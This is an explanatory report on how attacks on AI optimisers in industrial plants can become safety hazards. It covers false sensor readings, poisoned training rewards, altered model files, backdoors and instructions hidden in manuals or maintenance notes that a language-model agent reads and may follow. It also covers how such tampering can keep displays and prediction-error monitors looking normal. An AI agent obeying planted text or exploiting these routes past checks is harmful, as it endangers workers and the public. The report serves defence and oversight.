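# Manipulated AI optimisers in industrial processes: how security failures become safety hazards, and how plants can limit the harm

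## How AI optimisers fit into an industrial plant

An AI optimiser is software that uses a learned model or policy to choose, or recommend, the conditions at which an industrial process runs. Chemical works, gas plants and data centres use it to save energy and keep output steady. It adjusts quantities such as the temperature of a reactor or the flow of steam to a distillation column. Every plant has an operating envelope, the set of conditions within which its designers intended it to run safely. Moving these quantities outside that envelope can cause a fire, an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

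Someone who wants to damage the plant could target the optimiser. Manipulation here means deliberately altering an optimiser's data, model, objective, limits, instructions or output. A manipulated optimiser may still produce figures that look normal to control room operators. How much harm those figures can do depends on the equipment between the optimiser and the process, what the optimiser has permission to change, and whether anything independent of it can stop the process in time.

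### The control hierarchy

Operational technology (OT) is the computers, networks and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. At the lowest level, sensors measure physical properties such as temperature, and actuators such as valves and motors change something in the process. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, a controller interprets the sensor's measurement using a target value, called the setpoint, and works out a command for the actuator. The sensor, controller and actuator together form a control loop. The ordinary controllers that hold measured values at their setpoints make up the basic control system (in the standards, the basic process control system). In a chemical plant, they usually run on a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers with shared operator screens.

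Most of these controllers apply one short formula, PID, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that comes to this:

u = u₀ + P·e + I·Σ(e·Δt) + D·(de/dt)

Here u is the command to the actuator, u₀ is its usual value when the process is at the setpoint, e is the gap between measurement and setpoint, and Δt is the time between readings. P, I and D are gains that an engineer tunes. The first correction responds to the present gap, the second to the gap that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. As Brandner and Lucia point out, the formula cannot include a constraint such as a maximum reactor temperature, which engineers can respect only indirectly, through tuning. They can put limits and alarms around the loop, but a controller that applies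 the formula alone will follow a dangerous setpoint as accurately as a safe one.

Model predictive control (MPC) sits one level up and coordinates several loops. It uses a model f to predict the next state of the process, xₖ₊₁, from the present state xₖ and the inputs uₖ. At every step, the software looks for the sequence of inputs with the lowest total cost over the next N steps, subject to constraints that engineers write as g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0. It applies the first input, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Constraints are therefore explicit at this level, but the software can respect them only as well as its model predicts the plant. Brandner and Lucia warn that performance can deteriorate significantly when the model is wrong.

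The economic optimiser, also called real-time optimisation, sits at the top. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes its task as finding the steady operating point that gives the best yield or profit at current prices for raw materials and products. The optimiser makes these decisions every few hours or days, while the loops at the bottom respond within seconds. Machine learning can enter at any level. It may supply the model that a conventional optimiser uses, or replace the economic optimiser, the MPC or the controller outright. Two products that vendors sell as AI optimisers may therefore occupy quite different positions in the same plant.

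### From a calculated target to a moving valve

For example, a reactor whose contents give off heat may be cooled by a surrounding jacket of coolant. The economic optimiser calculates that a slightly hotter reactor would earn more at today's prices, and sends a new temperature to the MPC software. The MPC software calculates how to get there within its limits, perhaps by raising the temperature setpoint in several small steps. The basic control system then follows the setpoint using two loops, one inside the other. Brandner and Lucia describe this arrangement, called cascade control, as a frequent choice for reactor temperatures. The outer loop compares the reactor's temperature with the new setpoint and, because the reactor is too cool, calculates a warmer setpoint for the jacket. The faster inner loop partly closes the coolant valve to bring the jacket to that temperature. With less coolant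 flowing, the reactor warms up, the sensor registers the change, and both loops adjust the valve until the measured temperature matches the setpoint.

The valve moves within seconds of the last command, though the decision behind it may be hours old. Nothing below the MPC in this chain checks whether the reactor should run hotter. If an optimiser writes directly to the basic control system, the plant also loses the limits that the MPC would have applied.

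The safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from this chain and has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. Each protective task it performs, such as stopping the feed at high temperature, is a safety instrumented function (SIF). When a measurement passes a fixed threshold, the function brings the process to a safe state, which engineers call a trip. The trip doesn't depend on the setpoint or where it came from, so the SIS responds to an overheating reactor even if a manipulated optimiser is the cause. How reliably it responds, and how much time its threshold leaves, depend on the plant's design.

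The separation is not always complete. According to NIST, designers historically kept the SIS physically and logically apart from the rest of the control system. Some newer products, known as integrated control and safety systems, let the two communicate so that the basic control system can receive information from the SIS. This is useful to operators, but it may also give an intruder a route from one system to the other.

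### Safety and security

Engineers use "safety" to mean freedom from physical harm to people, property and the environment, and "security" to mean protection against unauthorised access or alteration. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, makes much the same distinction, with security covering the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A stolen password is a security failure, and it becomes a safety hazard if the thief can use it to move a reactor out of its operating envelope.

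The two fields developed around different causes of trouble. Safety engineers have mostly dealt with equipment that wears out or breaks at random, which they can analyse with statistics. Suppose each of two temperature sensors has a 1 in 100 chance of having failed when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that both have failed is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, so adding the second sensor makes it a hundred times less likely that the plant has no working sensor.

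This arithmetic does not hold against an intruder. If the same login reaches both sensors, the second adds almost no protection, because anyone who can falsify one can falsify the other within the same minute. Unlike a random fault, an attack might be timed for when the relief valve is out for maintenance. An attacker could also make a sensor give smooth, believable readings for hours, which a broken sensor does not usually do. Supervisory control systems are usually designed with significant redundancy, but NIST notes that redundancy may not be a sufficient countermeasure against a malicious attack. Past failure records also give no dependable rate for deliberate attacks, because these depend on who wants to attack and what they know. An engineer can still analyse such an attack, but has to ask what access would make it possible as well as how often the parts fail.

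### Degrees of authority

Authority is what the AI has permission to change. It comes in roughly three degrees, and the technical differences between them matter more than vendors' labels.

In an advisory setup, the optimiser displays a recommended setpoint and an operator decides whether to enter it. The optimiser needs to read plant data but does not need a connection for sending commands. Manipulated recommendations can still cause harm, but only if an operator acts on them.

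With action after approval, the software prepares a change, an operator confirms it and the system carries it out. To the operator this may feel much like advice, but the security risk is different because the optimiser now has a working connection to the controls. An intruder who can bypass or forge the approval can use that connection to change the process.

The third degree is direct writing, in which the AI changes setpoints without operator approval, within limits on their values and perhaps on their rate of change. Operators supervise and can take back control, but they do not review each action, which would be impractical on a process with a new decision every few minutes. The plant therefore relies mainly on the limits, so it is important who can edit them and whether they are on the same computer as the AI.

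These degrees describe how freely the AI may act, but a plant also has to decide how far down the hierarchy it may act. If the AI writes a setpoint, the PID controller still moves the valve, but if the AI writes the valve position itself, it replaces the controller.

### Classical optimisers, learned optimisers and language-model agents

In a classical optimiser, such as conventional MPC or real-time optimisation, engineers write down the model, the objective and the constraints, and a solver finds the best answer the constraints permit. The result may be hard to follow in a large plant, but an engineer can open the file and read the reactor's upper temperature limit.

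A learned optimiser derives some or all of this from data. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps the state of the process to an action, to raise the expected total reward. Brandner and Lucia observe that practitioners mostly handle constraints by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the agent violates one. This discourages violations during training, but nothing in the finished policy strictly forbids them. Brandner and Lucia propose a compromise in which the agent tunes the numbers in an expert-written operating recipe and the gains of the PID controllers beneath it, so the recipe stays readable. They tested this on a simulated polymerisation reactor.

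Language-model agents are the newest kind. They read a written description of the plant's condition and propose an action, and they can work without any training on that plant. CISA and its partners see language models as typical of business networks, with other machine learning closer to the equipment. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026), who works at the chemical company SABIC, placed a language model much closer to the equipment, above the basic control system of the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. The model was called on at regular intervals and whenever an alarm sounded. It could adjust setpoints within validated limits, switch on protective control schemes that engineers had prepared in advance, run an audited procedure, do nothing, or shut the plant down in an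 orderly way. It could not command a valve directly, and separate software checked every proposal. In one example, the accepted action took effect about three minutes of simulated time after the alarm.

The test covered 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise. Under basic control alone, the plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs. With Claude Sonnet-5 in charge of the upper layer, it stayed within all its hard limits in every run. A conventional advanced controller did equally well, and so did a fixed table of rules working through the same interface. The language model also identified the true fault in all 15 of the runs that had tripped under basic control, while the rule table did so in 2. The rule table's success in keeping the plant within limits suggests that much of the safety in this set-up came from the prepared actions and the checks around them, which an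 intruder would also have to get past.

### Three deployments

The best-known early case is Google, which began using AI recommendations in 2016 to reduce the energy its data centres spend on cooling, and let the AI act on its own two years later. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the operators prompted the change because they found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of cooling actions would affect energy use, and sent the selected combination to the site.

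Several things limited that choice. The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against safety constraints the operators had defined. The data centre's control system then checked the instruction again, against its own constraints. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, after which conventional rules took over. Google also confined the AI to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings as a result, though savings still grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months. Gamble and Gao present the data centre's check as a way of keeping the system within local constraints, but it also has security value, since someone who had broken into only the cloud software would still have faced limits stored elsewhere.

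Mistakes can have worse consequences in a chemical plant than in a cooling system. At Yokkaichi in Japan, ENEOS Materials uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, because conventional control had not managed it. ENEOS gave the task to a reinforcement-learning agent from the automation company Yokogawa. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports a 2026 conference talk by the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura, describes how the agent took over gradually. It first learned on a simulator that the team had built from plant data. For six months it only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and typed into the DCS, before it took direct control.

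The AI now sets the two valves, which operators used to do by hand. ENEOS had looked for a manual task because it did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked well. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits constrain the AI's output, the DCS alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can stop the AI and return to ordinary control. Plant staff quoted in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* add that the model works within 5% either side of the target level and that the plant has its own safety instrumentation.

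ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023, after a 35-day trial and most of a year in service. Yokogawa (2023) reported that holding the column's level took 40% less steam than under manual control, but this figure does not cover the whole plant's consumption. According to the same staff interview, operators telephoned during the trial to ask whether they should stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since grown comfortable with it, which is reasonable after years of good results, but it probably also means that a strange valve movement, which could be a sign of manipulation, now worries them less.

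The most recent of the three cases is also the largest. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated agents of the same type were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses an amine solution to wash carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide out of raw natural gas. Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator and introduced them in three phases, then connected them to its CENTUM VP control system so that the plant's existing safety functions would apply. In early results, the process used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. The announcement does not list the valves or setpoints that the agents may change, or the numerical limits on them, and it does not specify whether the existing safety functions include an SIS with separate sensors.

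All of this information comes from companies with something to sell or a success to report, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage. The accounts are specific enough to be useful on what the AI could change and on the systems around it. They are weaker evidence on security, because none of the companies describes a test in which someone deliberately altered the AI's data or commands. The fallback that Google and ENEOS describe also assumes that the conventional control system is still sound. If an intruder had compromised that system too, operators might have to run the process by hand. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 696 industrial practitioners by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, in which only 15% said their critical processes could keep up safe production for more than 48 hours without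 centralised control.

### How many plants let AI write to the controls

A separate SANS survey from the same year covered AI in industrial plants, and Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) gives the main results. Thirty-seven per cent of organisations are piloting or already using AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI deployments in operation, 26% can send data or commands back to the control system, usually through the cloud. For another 26%, respondents were unsure whether the deployment could do this.

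The 26% is a share of operational deployments, not of all plants. Even if every organisation in the 37% had an operational system, 26% of them would be a little under 10% of those surveyed. Writing data back could also mean anything from a single setpoint to a valve command. Neither Help Net Security's article nor the SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), the announcement of the webcast that presented the findings, gives the number of respondents. One of the webcast's two presenters came from OPSWAT, a security vendor. The percentages are therefore best treated as a rough guide.

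The uncertain 26% may be the more troubling group. A system in this group typically combines an AI platform, a cloud host and the automation vendor's equipment, and according to the survey report no single party documents whether the combination can send commands to the controls. Each supplier may describe its own part correctly while the plant owner remains unaware that a write path exists. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 11.9% of respondents had made and reviewed a formal map of the AI decisions that could directly affect the physical process, the safety systems or the continuity of operations. Security vendors sponsored that survey, and it mainly covered AI for cyber defence, so it does not measure process optimisers specifically. But without such a map, the owner cannot tell which setpoints an intruder could reach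 through the plant's AI and has no sound basis for deciding where the limits should go.

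## How an optimiser can be led to choose a harmful setpoint

At each step, an optimiser solves a problem that engineers can write in one line:

choose u to maximise J(x, u; m), subject to g(x, u; m) ≤ 0

Here u is the action, such as a new temperature setpoint, and x is the state of the plant, which the software estimates from measurements. The learned model m predicts how the plant will respond to u. J is the objective, for example profit or energy saved. The constraints g have the same form as in MPC, so a maximum reactor temperature is written as T − Tmax ≤ 0.

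A solver that works perfectly returns the best permitted action for the x, m, J and g it receives. Anyone who alters one of these can therefore change the action without touching the solver. An attacker can also work outside the formula, by altering the text that a language-model agent reads or the command on its way to the controller. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on learned controllers in much the same way, by whether they alter observations, actions, rewards or the model.

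A trained policy applies a single rule, u = π(x), instead of solving the problem again each time. Training has already combined m, J and g into that rule, so to change the objective, an intruder has to reach the training process or replace the policy file. The intruder can still tamper with the measurements whenever the policy is running.

### False measurements

Take an illustrative reactor that should convert 90% of its feed into product. An online analyser measures the conversion, and someone has altered its signal so that it reads 3 percentage points low. The reactor is in fact on target, but the optimiser receives a figure of 87%. Its model predicts that each extra kelvin (a step the same size as a degree Celsius) adds 0.6 points of conversion, so it calculates:

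(90 − 87) / 0.6 = 5 K

The optimiser raises the setpoint by 5 K, and the basic control system brings the reactor to the new temperature. True conversion rises to about 93%, but the analyser reports 90%. The optimiser makes no further change because it appears to have reached its target.

The optimiser correctly calculates 5 K from a reading of 87%, a target of 90% and a slope of 0.6, as a careful engineer would, but the reading is false and the reactor needed no change. The resulting rise of 3 points matches the model's prediction, so software that watches for prediction errors would not detect a problem. The operator sees a reactor on target and at the temperature set by the optimiser, even though the reaction is now releasing heat faster than before.

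More generally, the error in the setpoint is the error in the measurement divided by the slope. If the model predicted only 0.3 points per kelvin, the same false reading would lead to a 10 K rise. Tampering therefore shifts the setpoint most where the setpoint has a weak effect on the quantity being corrected.

The main integrity control is to compare the analyser's reading with evidence that does not pass through the analyser, such as a laboratory sample or a second instrument on a separate connection. CISA and its partners advise plants to train staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses. A heat balance might also help, but a reactor at 93% conversion gives off only about 3% more heat than one at 90%, and many heat balances are not that accurate. Authenticating the signal lets the optimiser verify where it came from and protects the data in transit,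 but it does not help if the intruder has changed the analyser's calibration. Routine calibration checks already give some protection if the intruder cannot also alter their results, because ordinary calibration drift would cause the same error.

False sensor data can disturb a process even when its controller does not use machine learning. Ye and Tang (2025), in *Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems*, simulated two reactors in series under a linear-quadratic regulator, a classical controller that calculates its action from a linear model and fixed weights. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of the model and studied how far false sensor data could disturb the process for a given chance of detection. Attackers had to accept a smaller disturbance to reduce that chance, but could cause a larger one at the same risk if they could falsify more of the four sensors.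 The sensors on the first reactor gave the attacker a better trade-off than those on the second, probably because the first reactor's contents flow into the second.

Ye and Tang's results suggest which sensors a plant should protect first. The study measures disturbance as a statistical distance from normal behaviour and does not count violations of a safety limit, so its results cannot be used to estimate how often tampering would cause an accident. In its tests on one or a few sensors, the false data were random noise around the true value, which affects a process differently from the constant error in the analyser example.

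### Experiments on learned controllers

Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller to do its task while staying within safety limits. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) tested whether controllers trained this way stay within those limits when someone tampers with the sensors. The tests used four simulated systems: a point robot that must reach a goal without entering hazards, a car that must circle a track without hitting the wall, an electric motor that must turn to one angle while avoiding two others, and a bicycle with targets for speed and steering. Without tampering, the controllers broke a safety limit in fewer than 2% of runs on the robot and car tasks, and fewer than 1% on the motor and bicycle tasks.

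The attacker could change every sensor reading by up to a fixed amount, ε. The attacker also knew the formal statement of the goals and safety limits, as is explicit in the 2024 conference version by Jiang and colleagues. Attackers differed in their knowledge of the system. The best-informed attacker knew both the control policy and how the system responds to each action, while the least informed knew neither and had to train a substitute policy to plan against. The table gives the share of 500 simulated runs in which the controller broke a safety limit.

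| Simulated system | Attacker knows policy and dynamics, ε = 0.01 | Attacker knows policy and dynamics, ε = 0.15 | Attacker knows neither, ε = 0.01 | Attacker knows neither, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 5.6% | 74.6% | 5.2% | 38.6% |
| Car on a track | 23.2% | 90.4% | 12.8% | 19.2% |
| Electric motor | 18.8% | 46.0% | 13.2% | 22.4% |
| Bicycle | 18.4% | 46.2% | 13.0% | 28.8% |

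These values of ε are absolute changes in the numbers the controller receives, not percentages. On the car task, the attacker's knowledge of the system raised the violation rate at the largest disturbance from 19% to 90%. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked controllers from four other safe-learning algorithms on the robot and car tasks. At the largest disturbance, the best-informed attacker caused violations in 55% to 80% of runs and the least informed in 18% to 27%.

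The altered readings also had to make the task appear to be going at least as well as it would have without tampering, much as the false analyser shows a reactor on target. Older attacks, designed only to reduce the controller's reward, usually caused breaches of safety limits less often. The exception was the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where performing well and staying safe are nearly the same. In a chemical reactor the two can conflict, because a higher temperature may improve output but reduce the safety margin. Good production figures are therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the controller.

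Keeping a controller secret may not protect a plant. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker no access to the policy and no statement of the safety rules. The attacker had only 20 recordings of each controller working normally and safely, and a simulator of the same task to practise in. During the attack, it could read the sensor values and change them within a cap. On a simulated car task with a corridor and a speed limit, the attack raised the average number of steps per run in which the controller broke a rule from 0.1 to about 257, out of a maximum of 300. On a similar drone task, the average rose from 0 to about 256. Both results are for the largest disturbance, which changed each reading by up to 0.20.

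Fan and colleagues tested the attack on five simulated tasks, each with three sizes of disturbance, and it did more harm than random noise of the same size in 12 of the 15 combinations. The attack worked about as well with recordings of a different safe controller doing the same task as with recordings of the target. In a driving simulation where the only rule was a speed limit, the number of steps per run that broke the limit rose from almost none to about 12, while the task score barely changed.

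The researchers then repeated the attack on a small camera-guided robot driving round an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, but in none of the 20 runs without interference and none of the 5 with random noise of the same size. Engineers who test a controller only with random sensor noise could therefore wrongly conclude that it is robust. In the robot test, the attacker altered camera data inside the control software, so the result assumes that an intruder already has access to that software.

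The defences gave mixed results. Training the controllers on tampered readings did little to stop this attack, though it helped against random noise. Another method, which penalises a controller for changing its action when its readings change slightly, reduced violations on one car task from 97 steps per run to fewer than 1. Controllers trained this way could be much worse at their normal work, and on one drone task the score fell by about half. Some cars had learned to drive more slowly. They had no violations at the two smaller disturbances, and at the largest their violations ranged from 29 to 68 steps per run, against 257 for the faster car. The equivalent in a plant would be to run further from the limits and accept a lower yield.

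None of these learned controllers ran a chemical process. Most of the tests involved vehicles or robots, which a controller steers directly through hundreds or thousands of quick decisions. An industrial optimiser usually writes setpoints at longer intervals, with ordinary controllers, alarms and trips around it. The attackers in the tests could also alter every reading at every step, and someone with that much access to a plant might be able to command the valves directly. For these reasons, the violation rates should not be applied to plants. It is more plausible that, in a plant too, limits learned in training can fail when readings are false, and that task performance can look normal while this happens. Both findings matter most where the learned controller moves valves itself, as at ENEOS, although ENEOS also keeps rule-based limits and interlocks outside the controller.

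### Poisoned training data and altered model files

An attacker can finish tampering with training data, known as poisoning, before the optimiser starts work, whereas false measurements have to continue for as long as the attacker wants the effect. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration, using controllers that learned from stored records. Each record contained a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. The attacker knew all the data and the learning method, and changed only the rewards.

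Ma and colleagues proved that, for a learner with a finite list of states and actions, an attacker can induce any policy by altering the rewards in the data. They also proved that the change needed grows in proportion to how much worse the chosen policy is than the best one, judged by the original data. A policy that scores almost as well as the best therefore needs only a small change. This could matter in process plants, where the most profitable conditions often lie close to a limit and a slightly more aggressive policy may score nearly as well.

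In a simulated vehicle test, the controller learned from 400 records in which an attacker had changed the rewards. The changes had a combined size of 0.73, about 0.6% of the rewards' own combined size of 112.94. The controller learned to drive the vehicle to the attacker's chosen destination instead of the original. Because the changes affected only the rewards, the controller's model of how the vehicle moves was as good as before, and a test of its predictions would have found no fault. The test shows that small changes can be enough, but it was a simulation with an unusually well-informed attacker, so it does not show that such changes would be easy to make in a plant.

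An intruder can also alter or replace the finished model file. The operator would probably see the same product name and version number and, in most conditions, ordinary recommendations. Before loading the file, the plant can use a digital signature or a hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents) to confirm that it is the approved one. Neither method can show that the approved model was trained on clean data. For that, the plant needs a protected copy of the original records and a log of who changed the training set and when.

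Plants can also test every new model on a fixed set of past situations before it goes live. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for language-model agents, with an update accepted only if the actions the updated agent proposes pass an independent check. The test covers only the situations in the set, so a model with a backdoor (a harmful response that appears only under particular conditions) would pass if the set didn't include those conditions.

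Accurate measurements give some protection against a bad model. Suppose the analyser in the illustrative reactor correctly reads 87% conversion, but someone has changed the model's slope from 0.6 to 0.3. The optimiser calculates a 10 K rise, which takes conversion to 93%, then a 10 K cut, which returns it to 87%. An operator would notice these swings. A more cautious optimiser that took only part of each calculated step would still settle at 90%. Even so, the bad model could cause harm, because a single 10 K step might be too much. The false analyser is harder to catch than the bad model because its readings hide the error it causes.

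### A changed objective or constraint

The objective J contains prices, costs and weights, often in a configuration file that staff update regularly. If someone raises the product price or removes a charge for catalyst wear, a hotter reactor may become the most profitable choice. A classical optimiser would still keep the new setpoint within its constraints. The operator might see only a higher estimated profit and a change that looks like a normal response to the market. The plant can require a second person to approve changes to this file, and can recalculate the reported profit using prices from a separate source.

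Loosening a constraint lets the optimiser go further. If someone raises Tmax, the display may still show the reactor within limits because it uses the altered figure. The plant can detect this by comparing the active limits with a master copy that neither the optimiser nor its maintenance accounts can change. That comparison can't detect a false value of x, which the optimiser also uses to check whether the constraint holds. If a temperature sensor reads 10 K low, the reactor can be almost 10 K over its limit while the software calculates that T − Tmax is still below zero. The comparison with the master copy still passes because Tmax hasn't changed.

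If a policy learns a safety limit only through a penalty in training, someone who reduces the penalty also weakens the limit. An engineer could not find this change by reading the finished policy, because no line in it states the limit.

### Instructions hidden in plant text

A conventional optimiser reads numbers, but a language-model agent may also read alarm descriptions, shift notes, operating procedures and equipment manuals. It receives these as text, the same form as its instructions. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text where the model will read it and may follow it as an instruction. According to Vyas and colleagues, prompt injection becomes a credible threat once a language model takes in text from the plant.

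An attacker can manipulate the agent without access to its conversation with the operator. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that placing content where the agent will look, such as in a document, an email or a database record, is enough. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of language models that produce compliance records, distinguishes instructions hidden in material the model retrieves from those in content sent to it directly. It also includes cases in which the attacker tricks a user into passing on the instruction. In a plant, the source might be a supplier's manual or a contractor's maintenance note, neither of which would normally count as part of the control system.

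An agent that can write setpoints is exposed to what *CounterSteer* (2026) calls parameter manipulation, in which the agent uses the correct tool for its task but with a value the attacker has chosen. A log would show an authorised agent calling an authorised function to change a reactor temperature, and only the number would be wrong. The operator may also see a fluent explanation that cites a document the attacker planted as a reason for the change.

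In earlier benchmarks cited by the survey, such attacks succeeded against leading models more than 60% of the time, and tests of coding assistants found success rates of 50% to 80%. None of these figures comes from a plant, and models have since improved. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which tested language models that read security logs, reports that current production-class models substantially mitigate direct injections. The older rates are therefore a poor estimate of today's risk, and there is no good figure for plant agents.

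Integrity controls for text start with knowing who can write to each source the agent reads. Vyas and colleagues also recommend logging every proposal with the text the agent retrieved, so that an investigator can trace a strange setpoint to a particular document. In their design, the model has no authority to act, and a separate validator must accept each proposal before it is carried out. CISA and its partners go further, saying that language models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions, mainly because they can invent plausible but false information even without an attacker.

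### A command altered on the way

The optimiser may choose a safe setpoint, but an intruder may alter it before it reaches the controller. In this case x, m, J and g are all sound, and the optimiser's log contains the safe setpoint. The optimiser's display shows the value it sent, while the control system's display should show the value in force, unless the intruder has altered that display too.

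The plant can authenticate commands so that the controller rejects any that have changed in transit. It can also read the active setpoint back from the controller and compare it with the one the optimiser sent. This comparison should run on a different computer from the optimiser, since someone who controls the sending machine could alter both values. Neither measure would catch the false analyser, because the optimiser itself commands the 5 K rise. Limits and filters on the command can restrict such a change, whatever caused it.

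### What AI adds

The basic weakness predates AI. A spreadsheet could do the calculation in the analyser example, and Ye and Tang simulated reactors with a classical controller. CISA and its partners wrote their guidance mainly for machine learning and language models, but say owners may also apply it to traditional statistical models and other rule-based automation. A plant that replaced its AI with a conventional optimiser would still need to protect its sensors, limits and commands.

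Prompt injection is the clearest addition. A maintenance note cannot give instructions to a conventional optimiser, however badly someone has secured the document store.

An intruder who tampers with the data an optimiser learns from can influence its decisions long after losing access to the plant. Classical models share this weakness when engineers fit them to plant records. The vehicle controller that Ma and colleagues misled was a linear-quadratic regulator, the same type that Ye and Tang used. The weakness therefore comes from trusting the records and does not require a neural network. A classical process model is easier to check, however, because many of its parameters have a physical meaning, such as the heat a reaction releases, and an engineer may recognise an impossible value. Engineers can rarely check the individual weights in a neural network this way.

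Neural networks can also be more sensitive to false inputs. In the analyser example, doubling the sensor error doubles the setpoint error, so an engineer can calculate the worst case for a given sensor error. With a neural network, a small change in the input can change the output sharply, and such changes may be hard to find by ordinary testing.

Opacity matters most after an incident. Staff can find any changes to a classical optimiser's objective and constraints by comparing them line by line with approved copies. With a learned policy, a comparison may show that the file has changed without showing what the change does. CISA and its partners list longer recovery times among the effects of AI that is hard to explain. Restoring an approved copy helps only if the plant knows that the tampering happened after approval.

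Plants have good reason to retrain their models, which become less accurate as equipment ages or production changes, but each update is another chance for altered data or files to enter. Retraining also makes tampering harder to detect, because staff expect a retrained model to behave a little differently and may attribute a harmful change to the update. The problem is worse if the plant does not control when the model is updated. Vyas and colleagues warn that providers may change cloud-hosted language models without notice, and advise plants to use a fixed model version and record it with every decision.

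AI products often depend on cloud connections, either to run a large model or to train on data from several sites, though a vendor could also host a conventional optimiser in the cloud. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the plant network without giving the AI lasting access back in. This suits an advisory system, but an optimiser that writes setpoints from the cloud needs a connection back into the plant network, which an intruder might also use.

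Even a one-way data flow puts a detailed record of the process outside the plant, and CISA and its partners warn that attackers could use such records to plan more precisely targeted damage. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, the attacker learned what it needed from recordings of normal, safe operation. If a plant uses a learned controller, its old operating data may help someone find false readings that would push the process past a limit, yet owners often treat such data as commercially sensitive at most.

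## How a harmful setpoint causes physical damage

The false analyser in the earlier example raised a reactor's temperature by 5 K. The danger depends on how much faster the reaction then gives off heat and whether the cooling can keep up.

### The heat balance of an illustrative reactor

Consider an illustrative reactor that runs at 350 K (77 °C), surrounded by a jacket of coolant at 340 K. The reaction inside is exothermic, meaning that it gives off heat. The jacket removes heat in proportion to the difference between the two temperatures:

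heat removed = UA × (T − Tc)

Here T is the temperature of the reactor, Tc is that of the coolant, and UA is a constant that combines the heat-transfer coefficient with the area of the wall. The heat given off grows much faster than this, because the rate of a reaction rises exponentially with temperature. How steeply it rises depends on the activation energy (the energy that molecules need before they react) divided by the gas constant, which is 9,000 K for this reactor. The heat output at temperature T, as a multiple of the output at 350 K, is:

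exp[9000 × (1/350 − 1/T)]

At 355 K this is exp(0.362), or 1.44, so a 5 K rise makes the reactor give off 44% more heat. To hold the reactor at 355 K, the temperature difference between reactor and coolant has to grow by the same factor, from 10 K to 14.4 K, which puts the coolant at 340.6 K. An operator watching only the jacket temperature would see almost no change, although the coolant must now remove 44% more heat, mostly by flowing faster.

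The calculation assumes that UA stays constant and that the reactant never runs low. In the false analyser example, little unreacted feed was left, so the steady heat output rose by only about 3%. The full 44% applies when plenty of unreacted material remains, for example early in a batch.

### Why 355 K depends on active control

A reactor also has to return to its steady temperature after a small disturbance. Suppose the coolant stays at a fixed temperature and the reactor warms slightly, by δ. The jacket then removes an extra UA × δ. The reaction, which was giving off heat at a rate Q, gives off an extra Q × (9000/T²) × δ, from the slope of the exponential. The reactor cools back down only if the extra removal is larger:

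UA > Q × 9000/T²

In steady operation Q equals UA × (T − Tc). Substituting this and cancelling UA gives the limit for stability without active control:

T − Tc < T²/9000

| Reactor temperature | Heat given off, relative to 350 K | Difference needed to remove it | Limit, T²/9000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 K | 1.00 | 10.0 K | 13.6 K |
| 352 K | 1.16 | 11.6 K | 13.8 K |
| 354 K | 1.34 | 13.4 K | 13.9 K |
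| 355 K | 1.44 | 14.4 K | 14.0 K |
| 360 K | 2.04 | 20.4 K | 14.4 K |

The reactor crosses the limit at about 354.6 K. Below that temperature, a small disturbance dies away even if the coolant valve sticks. At 355 K the disturbance grows, slowly at first, and only a controller that keeps adjusting the coolant can hold the reactor there. Engineers run some reactors this way on purpose, but here the higher setpoint has removed a protection that needed no software, and neither the optimiser's display nor the temperature reading shows the change.

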